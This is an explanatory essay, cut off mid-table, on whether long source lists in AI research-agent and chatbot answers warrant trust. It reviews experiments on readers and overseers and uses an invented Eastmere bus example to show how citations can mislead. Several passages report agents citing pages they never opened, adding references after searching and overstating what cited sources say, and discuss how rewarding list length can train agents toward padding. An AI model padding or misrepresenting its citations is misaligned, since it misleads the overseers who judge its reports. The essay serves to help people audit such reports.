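# Long source lists in AI research reports: how they affect trust, and how to audit them

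## What a source list can and cannot tell a reader

A research agent is an AI system that searches, reads and writes a cited report with little human direction. A user types a question and, some minutes later, receives several pages with links to web pages or scientific papers after many of the sentences. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) dates two of the main commercial versions to late 2024 (Google's Gemini Deep Research) and February 2025 (OpenAI's Deep Research). Chatbots and search engines now cite sources in their ordinary answers too.

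The overseer, the person or team responsible for judging the report, then has to decide whether to rely on it or, if the agent is still in training, whether to reward it. The overseer can see the source count at a glance. This is the number of sources a report cites, whether or not they support it. Checking whether they do takes far longer, so it is tempting to rely on the count instead. How well that works depends on what produced the list.

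### How an agent arrives at its citations

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence of steps that most research agents share. A language model first breaks the question into smaller tasks, some of which depend on others. It then carries out the tasks, searching, opening pages and running code as needed, and writes up what it has gathered as a narrative with citations. Many systems add a second model to criticise the draft. This reviewer often works from the same evidence as the writer, so it can catch a contradiction in the draft but still miss a mistake made during the search.

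Developers sometimes give these systems strict instructions. The prompt in *DAGent* (2026) tells the agent to keep a running "fact sheet" of figures and their sources, to go through a checklist before writing, and to resume searching if the evidence for any item is weak. But systems can be less careful in practice. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found that GPT Luna 5.6, working with web search, opened only 19% of the pages it cited. For the rest, it presumably relied on search results or its training.

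An agent can also add sources after its search stage. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) examines Asta, an assistant that writes literature reports for scholars. For half of the queries, the finished report cited more works than the search stage had retrieved as relevant, which suggests that Asta still adds papers while it writes. An agent's source list may come from reading, as a scholar's bibliography should, but the list's length doesn't guarantee it.

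### The parts of a cited sentence

Here is an invented sentence of the kind that agents write, with three invented sources:

> Free buses cut car traffic in the centre of Eastmere by 18% in their first year (A, B, C).

A is the town council's own evaluation of the bus scheme, B is a story in a regional newspaper, and C is an article in a transport magazine.

The Eastmere sentence makes one claim, which is a statement that someone could check. Each letter is a citation that ties the claim to a source, and the sources are the three documents. An audit grades claim-citation pairs, each made up of one claim and one source cited for it, so the Eastmere sentence holds three pairs. For example, *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) judges a claim with several citations separately against each source.

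Pairs outnumber sources, often by a lot. Asta's reports typically contain between 70 and 80 in-text citations, many more than the works in their reference lists, because the same paper is cited repeatedly. The number of pairs also depends on the counting rules. The program used in *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) splits reports into pairs and assigns a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so one link at the end of a five-sentence paragraph can make five pairs.

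A cited source supports a claim if the source, read in context, warrants the claim as worded. Suppose the council's evaluation found 18% fewer cars on weekday mornings and did not count at other times. Document A would then be real, on topic and contain the right number, but it would not support the Eastmere sentence. Citations can fail in several ways, the most extreme being the fabricated citation, which points to a work that does not exist. Support also differs from truth. The council may have miscounted, in which case a faithful citation repeats a false figure, and a claim can be true without any citation.

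### How long the lists are

*Sources of Truth* (Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) counts the citations in everyday AI answers to mental health questions. In June and July 2026, seven annotators put twenty English questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview, five times each, and recorded every link. ChatGPT averaged 27.3 citations per answer, rising to 37.2 when the annotators added "List your Sources." to the question. The averages for Perplexity and Google barely changed.

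The median answer from all three products had between 10 and 12 citations, so a few enormous ChatGPT answers, mostly about medication or treatment guidelines, pulled up its mean citation count. ChatGPT's overall English mean ranged from 24 to 39 depending on which annotator's work was left out. The annotators also recorded overlapping links, and recorded a requested source list in addition to the links in the text, so part of the rise from 27 to 37 may be the same sources counted twice. Nobody checked whether the links led to the right pages. One answer about anxiety medication cited a dozen Mayo Clinic links and Wikipedia's entry on mayonnaise, which was included in the source count.

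Other measurements put ChatGPT lower. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, recorded 12.6 citations per question for ChatGPT, within a range from 6.5 for Alibaba's Qwen to 52.2 for xAI's Grok. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) used a different set of 651 queries, counted each address once, and found 2.0 pages per answer for ChatGPT and 10.1 for Gemini. For systems in deep-research mode, *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) reports averages from 4.4 citations per run for Mistral 3.5 to 20.6 for Claude Opus 4.8.

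Much of this variation has little to do with how well anyone researched the answer. Nguyen and colleagues point to interface design: Perplexity shows a fixed number of source cards, while ChatGPT places links throughout its text with no apparent cap. When they sent the same questions to a comparable OpenAI model through the developer interface, citations fell from 22.0 per response to 3.8, across all languages. (OpenAI does not disclose which model serves the free product, so the model may differ as well as the packaging.)

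### When a long list is evidence of accuracy

A long list is evidence of accuracy only if long lists are commoner among accurate reports than among inaccurate ones. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Write the chance that a report is accurate as odds, so that 50% is 1 to 1 and 20% is 1 to 4. Then:

odds of accuracy, given a long list = prior odds × P(long list | accurate) ÷ P(long list | inaccurate)

The Bayes factor for a long source list is the probability that an accurate report has one, divided by the probability that an inaccurate report does. If 80% of accurate reports and 30% of inaccurate reports have long lists, the factor is 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7. An overseer who thought a report as likely accurate as not should move from 50% to 73% on seeing a long list. If only one in five of the agent's reports is accurate, the same list moves the overseer from 20% to 40%, so the report is still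 probably inaccurate. A short list counts against a report, with a factor of 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.29.

The 80% is useful only when compared with the percentage of inaccurate reports that have long lists. If that were also 80%, the factor would be 1 and a long list would not be evidence either way. So why expect the two percentages to differ?

The traditional reason to treat a long source list as a sign of quality is the effort it takes to compile. In economists' accounts of costly signalling, as *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (2026) summarises them, a text is informative about its producer when it is harder to produce for those who lack the quality in question. Assembling forty relevant references used to take weeks in a library, and a careless author was unlikely to spend that time. An agent can add a fortieth link with almost no effort. Suppose readers like long lists, and the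 producers of good and bad reports respond by padding. Long lists might then appear in 90% of good reports and 75% of bad ones, so that seeing one multiplies the odds that a report is good by only 1.2. If the shares later reach 95% for both, the factor falls to 1, and an overseer who gave the report a 50% chance of being good before seeing its list would still give it 50% afterwards. The ease of adding links leads to this only if someone rewards length.

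Something very similar has happened to job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for a job and attach a short written proposal. Before language models spread, workers who tailored their proposals to the job were more likely to complete it, and employers were willing to pay more to hire them. Making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised the worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26. After language models made tailoring nearly effortless, proposals looked better than ever, but tailoring stopped predicting successful completion and employers' willingness to pay for it fell sharply.

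The evidence on research agents is thinner, but it doesn't support trusting a report more because it cites more sources. Singha Roy and colleagues scored how far agents' conclusions overstate the documents they cite. Across combinations of system and test set, citing more documents went with more overstatement (a correlation of 0.37, just short of conventional significance). Within a single system, the correlation was only 0.03, so someone who uses one agent every day would learn almost nothing from today's list being longer than yesterday's. Onweller and colleagues found that model providers whose systems cited more had a smaller share of citations that held up. Both studies measure fidelity to sources, not truth, and neither estimates the two percentages needed to calculate the Bayes factor. A longer list could still be modest evidence of accuracy in some fields, if only because questions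 with a large literature may be easier to get right.

### Ten pages, one source

There is a second condition. Even if every page on the list supports the claim, the pages add up only if they are independent.

Suppose that a page reporting the 18% figure is four times as likely to appear if the figure is right as if it is wrong. One such page multiplies the odds by 4. Ten pages whose authors each counted the cars for themselves multiply the odds by 4 ten times over, which comes to about a million. Now suppose that the council issues a press release and ten outlets reprint it without checking. Once the release is out, the reprints are just as likely to appear if the figure is wrong as if it is right. Each has a Bayes factor of 1. The ten pages together multiply the odds by 4, exactly as the release alone would have done. (An outlet that does some checking, and prints 90% of correct releases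 but only 60% of incorrect ones, adds a factor of 1.5.)

The Eastmere sentence has this problem. The newspaper and the magazine both took their figure from the council's press release, so all three citations lead back to one count of cars, made by the council, which runs the buses. An auditor could open all three documents, find the figure in each, and pass all three pairs without finding any evidence independent of the council.

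In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao, all of which had passed an automatic check of the final answer. In 33.2% of them, several cited web addresses traced back to the same origin, which they call a root. That is only one service, but so much web content is copied that the problem is hard to avoid. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. They treat this as a lower bound because many articles' copies lay outside the sample. Most of the genuine copies they labelled were agency stories or articles shared between newspapers with the same owner, and only a small share were press releases.

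Rewording hides the connection between pages that share a source. The same detector recognised 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 200 articles that a language model had rewritten without changing the facts. To count the original sources behind a list, an overseer will usually need to read each page to find where it got its information, since comparing the wording is not enough.

### Trust, accuracy and checking

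People who ask whether citations make a report trustworthy may be asking any of three questions. The first is whether the list raises trust, which has to be tested in experiments on readers. The second is whether the report is accurate, which depends on whether its claims match the facts. The third is whether anyone can check the report, which depends on the form of the citations, access to the sources, and the checker's time and skill.

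Answers whose sources support them better are not necessarily more accurate or complete. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google and graded the AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above the search results, against criteria written by physicians. Overviews whose statements had better support in their cited pages were no more accurate or complete (a correlation of 0.01). Overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the available points, compared with 39.2% for those with citations. One explanation the researchers offer is that the model answers from its training and then finds pages to match. Programs did the grading, and their errors would blur a real relationship, so a weak one may exist, and shorter questions did show a correlation of 0.06. But in this setting, the mere presence of citations was almost no evidence either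 way about an overview's quality (a Bayes factor of about 1).

Whether a report is easy to check is a separate question from whether it is true. A false report with precise links is easy to check, since a reader who opens the council's evaluation can find the detail about weekday mornings, while a true report with no links may be impossible to check. According to Rasheed and colleagues, the main burden on a careful reader is working out which passage supports which sentence, and every additional source adds to it.

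The most important of the three questions depends on the overseer. A reader wants an accurate answer but seldom checks the sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview led to a click on a cited source. A preference rater compares reports and picks the better one, and developers use these choices in training. For example, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) derives grading criteria from them. Whatever raises a rater's trust can therefore shape the next agent, whether or not the report is accurate.

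An automated judge is a language model that scores answers in a person's place, and it can be as easily impressed as a person. Metales and colleagues showed such judges false claims about invented people. Phi4, a small model, accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reprints. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none when told in a note that the reprints shared one source. Finally, an institution such as a hospital, a ministry or the company that trains the agent seldom reads a given report closely, but it can set the terms on which its staff accept one, including how the citations must look before anybody checks them.

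## Whether citations raise trust when they are wrong

A cited answer may make a true statement but link to a dead or unrelated page, or it may make a false statement with good links. Experiments have mostly tested these faults separately. Bad links did not noticeably lower readers' trust in an answer, while good links helped some readers reject a false one.

The experiments also measured different things. In most of them, trust means what people say about an answer in a questionnaire. Reliance means what they do with the answer, such as submitting it as their own. For an overseer, the harm comes from reliance on wrong answers. Trust is easier to measure, and the largest experiments measured only that.

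### Bad links under the same text

For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) recruited 4,927 American adults, roughly matched to the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each participant read answers to nine search queries on public affairs, ranging from gun control to how often adults need vaccines. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, and every group read the same words. One group of 814 saw the text alone, and another of 785 saw it with clickable references. Four other groups saw different variations, such as coloured highlighting of doubtful statements. Li and Aral assigned participants to groups at random, so a systematic difference in trust between the first two groups must come from the references.

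After each answer, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the "biased" rating and averaged all five into a trust score. They also asked whether participants would share the answer with a friend interested in the topic.

References had small effects, raising the trust score by 0.091 points and willingness to share by 0.121. The gain in trust is less than a tenth of the standard deviation in the reference group, which was about 1.2 points even after adjusting for the topic and the participants' backgrounds. The evidence for this gain is also weaker than the main regression's p-value of below 0.001 suggests, because that regression treats nine ratings from one person as if they came from nine people. When Li and Aral reshuffled the group assignments 500 times to see how often chance alone produced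 a difference this large, they got p-values of 0.030 for trust and 0.044 for sharing.

To test the effect of link validity, the researchers tampered with links shown to the reference group. They used seven of the nine queries, and each participant saw a bad link in three of the seven, chosen at random. The bad link was broken for five queries and opened an irrelevant page for the other two. A bad link lowered the trust score by 0.021 points (standard error 0.014) and willingness to share by 0.008 (standard error 0.026), but neither change is distinguishable from zero.

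The 95% confidence interval for the change in trust runs from roughly −0.05 to +0.01, so a bad link may have reduced trust by up to about half of what references add, but probably did not erase the whole gain. The estimate for irrelevant pages alone is much less precise (−0.009, standard error 0.066) and is compatible with a loss bigger than the entire gain. Li and Aral also replaced only one link in each answer. They found that readers do not trust an answer less because of a single bad link, but they did not test what happens when the whole list is bad.

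Participants shown references looked at them a little, making 0.33 more clicks per page and staying about six seconds longer than people who saw the text alone, mostly on the first few queries. The count covers every click on the page, so it does not show how many people opened a source. A bad link made no detectable difference to clicks or time. Participants spent longest on whichever answer came first, and those who met a bad link there trusted that answer and the later ones about as much as everyone else did.

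References raised trust significantly on only three of the nine topics: jobs lost to AI, civilian oversight of the police, and government policy against inflation. They had no significant effect on trust for gun control, immigration, taxes on the wealthy, universal healthcare, vaccines or climate change. Police oversight was one of five questions that Li and Aral adapted from a set known to divide Democrats and Republicans, which doesn't fit very well with the idea that references raise trust most among readers who have not made up their minds.

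The inflation answer is the most interesting of the nine because it was wrong. Google's text recommended raising government spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article on seven ways governments fight deflation. A careful reader of the reference could have caught the mistake, but participants who saw the references trusted the answer more than those who did not. This is only one answer, but it is the experiment's closest test of a false claim whose citation reveals the error.

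### Good links under a false answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) paired some wrong answers with sound links. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from a fictional AI system called Theta. Participants did not know that half of the responses were wrong. Half of the responses included three links, and half included a paragraph of explanation.

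The links came from the AI search engine Perplexity. Kim and colleagues looked through them and found that the pages were all real, relevant and generally accurate. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web on their own. They then submitted an answer, so the share who repeated Theta's wrong answers is a measure of reliance. These are the results for responses without an explanation:

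| | Theta wrong, no links | Theta wrong, links | Theta right, no links | Theta right, links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who gave Theta's answer | 78.2% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Rating of Theta's justification (1–7) | 2.81 | 3.90 | 2.58 | 4.45 |
| Confidence in own answer (1–7) | 4.92 | 5.43 | 4.55 | 5.50 |
| Minutes spent on the question | 0.89 | 1.39 | 1.05 | 1.24 |

Links cut agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points and raised agreement with right answers by six. The six-point rise was not significant on its own, but the difference between the two changes was (p = 0.002). When Theta also gave an explanation, links reduced agreement with wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%.

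This is evidence that sources can protect readers, and it is the best evidence against a pessimistic reading of Li and Aral. But the protection was modest. Even with three good links, about two-thirds of participants repeated a false answer, more than the half who would have done so by tossing a coin. The questions were unusually hard because Kim and colleagues had picked ones that most people in a pilot got wrong. That is why participants agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

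Most participants never looked at the sources. They opened at least one link 22% to 28% of the time, depending on the type of response. If the whole ten-point fall in agreement came from the 28% of cases in which someone opened a link under a wrong answer, agreement in those cases would have fallen by about 36 points. That is plausible, since 45 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer when the linked pages contradicted it.

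Readers who open a source can still miss the error. In an earlier, smaller study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. In eleven cases, participants checked the sources for a wrong answer. They reached the right answer in seven and still accepted ChatGPT's answer in four.

### More trust, less reliance

The second row of the table seems to contradict the first. When Theta was wrong, links made participants less likely to use its answer, but participants rated its justification more than a point higher when it included links. The ratings alone would suggest that links make people more gullible, while the submitted answers alone would suggest the opposite.

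Both can be true because the averages mix two groups of readers. Most participants did not open a link and saw only an answer that looked better supported. For them the links were a credibility cue, a surface feature that readers use to judge reliability without examining the content. The minority who opened a link could find out that the answer was wrong. The free-text comments fit this account. Besides the 45 people who reported a conflict with the sources, 29 wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer because it came without links, a reason unrelated to whether it was right.

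Confidence is harder to interpret. It rose from 4.92 to 5.43 when Theta was wrong, but participants were rating confidence in their own final answer. The rise could therefore reflect either misplaced trust in Theta or the confidence of participants who had caught its mistake.

Trust can also fall without any change in reliance. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review an experiment in which an intervention about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but left them just as influenced by particular false statements. They recommend measuring scepticism, checking and reliance separately. Most of the studies they reviewed measured only reliance and assumed the earlier steps.

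So we cannot work out from Li and Aral's 0.091 points how many people would act on a bad answer. Their question about sharing is closer to behaviour, but it still measures intention. The experiment does show that readers trusted answers with references slightly more, even when a reference was bad.

### How easily the error comes to light

If opening the source is what protects a reader, sources that nobody can open should offer no protection. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing this by showing 5,151 American users of AI a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The screenshot included source icons under the answer, an indication of the chatbot's confidence, both or neither. The answer was either right or badly wrong, and the wrong drug answer gave five times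 the usual starting dose.

Participants rated right answers as only slightly more accurate than wrong ones (3.78 versus 3.63 out of 5). Answers with source icons alone scored 3.79, but no two designs differed significantly on this measure. Trust was 0.16 standard deviations higher with source icons than with a percentage showing the chatbot's confidence. Once the researchers revealed whether an answer was correct, the design no longer mattered, and participants trusted right answers 1.9 standard deviations more than wrong ones.

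This result is weak evidence against Li and Aral because the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as theirs. The published statistics imply that about 1,040 participants saw either source icons alone or no indicator, roughly 520 in each group. With groups of that size, the experiment would miss an effect of 0.08 standard deviations about three times in four. The two experiments are compatible if the mere presence of sources has a small effect, which is also what one would expect from a cue that takes a second to notice.

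Warren, Eser and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users, several of whom treated links as a sign of effort. One said a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research." But an agent may cite pages it never opened, as the previous section showed.

At the other extreme, some experiments put the evidence directly in front of the reader. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. The system was wrong about half the claims. Each verdict came with two documents that participants could open on the same page. For every claim, 64% opened both, and only three people never opened any. Participants accepted 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the incorrect ones.

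The 35.7% is about half the figure that Kim and colleagues found, but most of that gap may come from the task. Participants in this experiment could either use the system's verdict or choose to "do more research", which was an easy way to avoid committing. They also knew they were evaluating the system and had up to five minutes for each claim. The experiment had no group without documents, so it can't show how many errors the documents helped participants catch. The high rate at which participants opened the documents is the more reliable finding, and it suggests that convenience strongly affects whether people look at them.

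People who trusted the system more also used its evidence less (a correlation of −0.29) and followed its advice more often (0.43). Warren, Sun and colleagues did not manipulate trust, so causation could run in either direction. Trusting people may see no need to check, or people who check may find mistakes and lose trust. If the first explanation is right, anything that raises trust could also reduce checking.

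*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) went further by testing citations that reveal the error. Its chatbot makes claims about visitors to an online shop, and each citation opens a panel that shows how a number was calculated. In one experiment, 90 people who worked with data rated ten such claims, four of them wrong. A third saw the claims alone, a third saw them beside the code that produced them, and a third saw them with the citation panels.

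On a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate), people rated the wrong claims 1.63 with no evidence, 0.03 with code and −2.17 with citations. They rated the correct claims 1.11 with no evidence, 2.40 with code and 2.79 with citations. Citations lowered the ratings of wrong claims and raised those of correct ones, and both changes were far larger than in any of the experiments on web links.

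However, the interface marked in red any claim that disagreed with the calculation, along with the mismatch. This suits the product that Law and colleagues had in mind, in which a second AI agent checks the claims of the first, but it makes the result a poor guide to ordinary citations. A research agent that could identify its false claims would presumably leave them out.

The group with code is a better comparison, since they had evidence on the screen and no red marks. One false claim was that email brings in about 45% of visitors aged 45 to 70. The calculation had left out the age filter, so the figure covered visitors of all ages. The Eastmere sentence makes the same kind of mistake, presenting a count of cars on weekday mornings as a count of all traffic. Readers could find the missing filter by going through the code, but on average they ended up undecided. Some of this must be because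 code is hard to read, as about half the group were beginners or had never programmed.

Showing people the errors lowered their ratings of the chatbot. Participants who saw the citation panels rated its overall reliability at 0.77, compared with 1.80 among those who saw the code. A developer who cared only about users' trust would therefore have done better to show them the code and let the errors go unnoticed. Law and colleagues asked participants for ratings, not decisions, so their experiment does not show how many people would have acted on the false claims.

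### Why the results differ

A link can save a reader from a false answer only if the reader opens it and the page reveals the error. Write *q* for the share of readers for whom both of these happen, and suppose that they all drop the answer. Suppose also that links make everyone else *b* percentage points more likely to accept it, because it looks well supported. If 78% of readers would accept the answer without links, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, then:

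change in acceptance, in percentage points = *b* × (1 − *q*) − 78 × *q*

The observed change of −10 points follows if *b* is zero and 13% of readers found the error, or if *b* is 5 and 18% found it. Either is possible, since 28% opened a link. In Li and Aral's experiment, by contrast, readers could not learn from a broken link whether the answer was true. With *q* close to zero, the experiment measured only the small credit that readers give for the presence of links.

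By the same calculation, if *b* is 5, which is only a guess, links reduce acceptance of a false answer when more than 6% of readers find the error, and increase it when fewer do. People in the experiments had little to do except evaluate answers. If only 1% of readers open a source, the click rate reported earlier for AI Overviews, then *q* cannot exceed 1%, and links would make readers about 4 points more likely to accept the false answer.

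In a pilot study, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park tried to separate readers who check citations from those who do not. They gave participants quiz answers with a citation that was either relevant or plainly unrelated. When participants checked the citation, they adopted 58% of answers with a relevant one and 16% of answers with an unrelated one. Across all answers, checked or not, the rates were 60% and 55%. This fits the account above, as does earlier work the paper cites, including an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which irrelevant citations raised trust. But the pilot had six participants, and its numbers are hard to believe. They imply that people adopted nearly every unchecked answer with an unrelated citation and only about 60% of those with a relevant one, although nobody could tell the two apart without checking.

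Unrelated citations can also lead readers to reject true answers. Half of the pilot's answers were correct whether or not the citation matched, so participants who rejected an answer because of its citation were often wrong to do so. A bad citation is a stronger reason to look for a better source than to conclude that the claim is false.

The quality of the sources also matters, because a page can repeat an error instead of revealing it. Kim and colleagues used pages that were generally accurate, so opening one usually brought the reader closer to the truth. The Eastmere sentence has worse sources, since only the council's evaluation mentions weekday mornings and the two articles just repeat the 18%. A reader who opened one of the three at random would have a one-in-three chance of finding the error. Otherwise, they would see the 18% repeated and become more convinced.

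## Whether a longer source list raises trust further

The experiments in the previous section mostly compared answers with sources to answers without them. Nearly every research agent's report cites something, so overseers are more likely to be comparing a report with ten sources to one with fifty. For them, it matters whether trust keeps rising after the first few sources. The results of the two main studies seem to conflict. In an experiment, readers trusted answers with five citations about as much as answers with one, but in a large set of votes, people tended to prefer answers with more citations.

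### When sheer number persuades

In 1984, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published an experiment on how the number of arguments affects readers. Undergraduates read an editorial in favour of a new campus policy, a comprehensive examination. According to the Rotman School of Management, the editorial gave either three or nine arguments, the arguments were either weak or strong, and the readers had either a low or a high stake in the policy. *“Top 10” reasons* quotes some of the arguments. A strong one was that the university would earn the highest rating from a national accrediting board. A specious one compared setting the exams for graduate students alone to racial discrimination.

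The number of arguments had its clearest effect on people who were not thinking hard. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) report in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* that readers who seemed to be relying on rules of thumb agreed more with nine arguments than with three. Readers with a high stake responded to extra arguments according to their quality.

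Petty and Cacioppo's general theory, set out in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986), is that people may change their minds by thinking through the case for something or by responding to a simple cue, such as an expert's name or the number of arguments. The cue matters more when people are less willing or able to think the case through. One of their examples is a cigarette advertisement that lists twenty reasons to prefer the brand. An older smoker may study the reasons for what they reveal about health, while a teenage non-smoker may briefly think better of the brand just because there are so many.

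The theory predicts that readers who can't or won't check a report's sources will trust it more if the list is longer, whether or not the sources support it. A busy official may not care enough about the report to open its sources, and a layperson may be unable to follow forty papers on molecular biology. The theory also predicts that opinions formed this way fade sooner, but that won't help an overseer who has to accept or reject the report the same day.

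Other experiments cast some doubt on this prediction. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, found almost the reverse. Readers who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, while those who did not were unaffected by the number and responded to how likeable the communicator was. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* describes a later experiment that compared nine arguments with three and found no significant main effect. Perhaps hurried readers rely on the number of arguments only when no easier cue is available. A research report offers several other cues, including its length, layout and confident tone.

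Arguments also differ from citations. The Rotman article mentions mock jurors who thought a defendant guiltier when the prosecution made more arguments. That may have been sensible, since the jurors learned something from each argument. Readers learn nothing about the topic from a second citation after the same sentence until they look at the source.

A theory from the sociology of science deals directly with references, treating them as a way to persuade. It holds that scholars justify the validity and importance of their own results by citing papers they recognise as authoritative. If references work through authority, a famous journal or institution could still sway a reader who never checks the sources, but forty unfamiliar names should persuade that reader little more than four would. So the psychological theory predicts that the length of the list matters to such a reader, while the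 sociological one suggests that it matters more which sources are on it.

### One citation against five

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) directly tested how the number of citations affects trust. In March 2024, 303 people recruited online each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their choice through a website built for the study. The site cut long answers to three sentences and showed each answer with zero, one or five citations. Each participant saw the same number of citations on every answer, and rated their trust in each one on a slider from 1 (least trusting) to 10 (most trusting).

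The site, not ChatGPT, chose the citations. It searched Google for pages relevant to each finished answer and attached the top result or the top five. Ding and colleagues call these citations valid, though this means only that Google ranked them as relevant. Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 87 got random ones instead, which the site took from earlier participants' questions. Both kinds appeared as bracketed numerals, and hovering over one revealed the web address.

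| Citations shown | Answers rated | Mean trust (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,064 | 7.73 |
| One | 959 | 8.10 |
| Five | 1,017 | 8.17 |

The first citation added 0.37 points, a statistically significant difference. The next four together added 0.07, which was not significant. Ding and colleagues suggest that later citations add less because one well-chosen citation may be enough to confirm an answer.

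That is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out a real effect of the number of citations. Like Li and Aral's main regression, their test treats repeated ratings by the same person as independent (about 3,000 ratings from 303 people). If two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.3, which is only a guess, the standard errors nearly double, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between one citation and five runs from about −0.3 to +0.45. Four more citations might therefore add nothing or as much as the first one did.

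The averages for one and five citations also mix valid links with random ones. Five relevant links could raise trust more than one does, while five random links could lower it more, and these effects could cancel out in the average. Participants also trusted the answers a good deal even without citations, which left limited room for trust to rise. Many probably asked questions they already knew the answer to.

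### Did random citations raise trust?

In their abstract, Ding and colleagues write that citations raised trust even when they were random. In their results, they write that random citations made answers significantly less trustworthy. The two statements use different comparisons, as their regression shows (leaving out the terms for age, education and so on):

trust = baseline + 0.394 × (has citations) − 0.268 × (citations are random)

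An answer with valid citations scores 0.394 points above one with no citations. An answer with random citations scores 0.268 points below one with valid citations, which is still 0.126 points above one with no citations.

The abstract still overstates the evidence. A gain of 0.126 is only slightly larger than its likely standard error, even if every rating is treated as independent. The gain in the raw averages is larger, about 0.26, but it is also hard to distinguish from zero after allowing for repeated ratings by the same people. Ding and colleagues directly compared random citations with no citations, but only for answers whose citations participants had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, against 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant.

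The lower trust in answers with random citations is also hard to explain. A random citation looks just like a valid one until someone hovers over it, and participants hovered over a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8%. If those answers accounted for the whole difference, hovering would have had to lower trust in them by more than 2.5 points. But trust in checked answers with random citations averaged only about 0.7 points below the average for all answers with valid ones. Participants who had found a random citation also did not trust later answers noticeably less.

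Part of the penalty may therefore have arisen because slightly more trusting people happened to end up in the valid group. If so, readers gave random citations nearly as much credit as valid ones, which would fit Li and Aral's finding that a bad link made no noticeable difference to trust.

### More links, more checking

Of the participants who saw five citations, 58% checked at least one, compared with 25% of those who saw a single citation. This suggests that a longer list could partly protect readers by prompting them to check sources. Petty and Cacioppo's theory allows for this, because it holds that a feature of a message can act as a cue and also affect how closely people examine the message.

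However, five numerals give people more to hover over than one. If each participant had an independent 25% chance of hovering over each numeral, 76% (1 − 0.75⁵) would hover over at least one of the five. The actual figure was lower, so the longer list may have received more checks in total but fewer per link. Some hovers may also have been accidental, which is more likely with five numerals than with one. Even a deliberate hover showed only an address, so the share of answers for which anyone read a source is probably well below 9.8%.

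Participants who checked citations tended to trust the answers less, much as in Warren, Sun and colleagues' experiment. Ding and colleagues expected this, following the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means monitoring them less. But here too, either could have caused the other, because the experiment could not control who checked.

Nobody graded ChatGPT's answers either. The experiment measured how far citations raised trust, without showing whether the extra trust was deserved.

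### What people vote for

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of answers. Its data come from a public website of the same name, where a user types a question, two anonymous AI systems with web search answer it side by side, and the user can vote for the better answer. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, 11,650 people from 136 countries held about 24,000 conversations with 13 models and cast about 12,000 votes.

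To analyse the votes, Miroyan and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn the results of paired contests into scores. Each AI system has a score *s*, and the chance that A beats B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*s*A − *s*B))

Equal scores give each system a 50% chance. To study citations, the researchers took the difference in the number of citations between the two answers, multiplied it by a coefficient, β, and added the result to the difference in scores. They first normalised the citation difference, as Arena, which runs the website, had already done for features such as answer length. If β is positive, answers with more citations tend to win. Each system keeps its own score, so a positive β can't simply mean that better systems cite more.

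The table converts each coefficient into the chance that an answer wins if it has a one-unit advantage on the normalised scale and the two systems are otherwise equal.

| Feature of the answer | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Number of supporting claim-citation pairs | 0.29 | 57% |
| Number of irrelevant claim-citation pairs | 0.27 | 57% |
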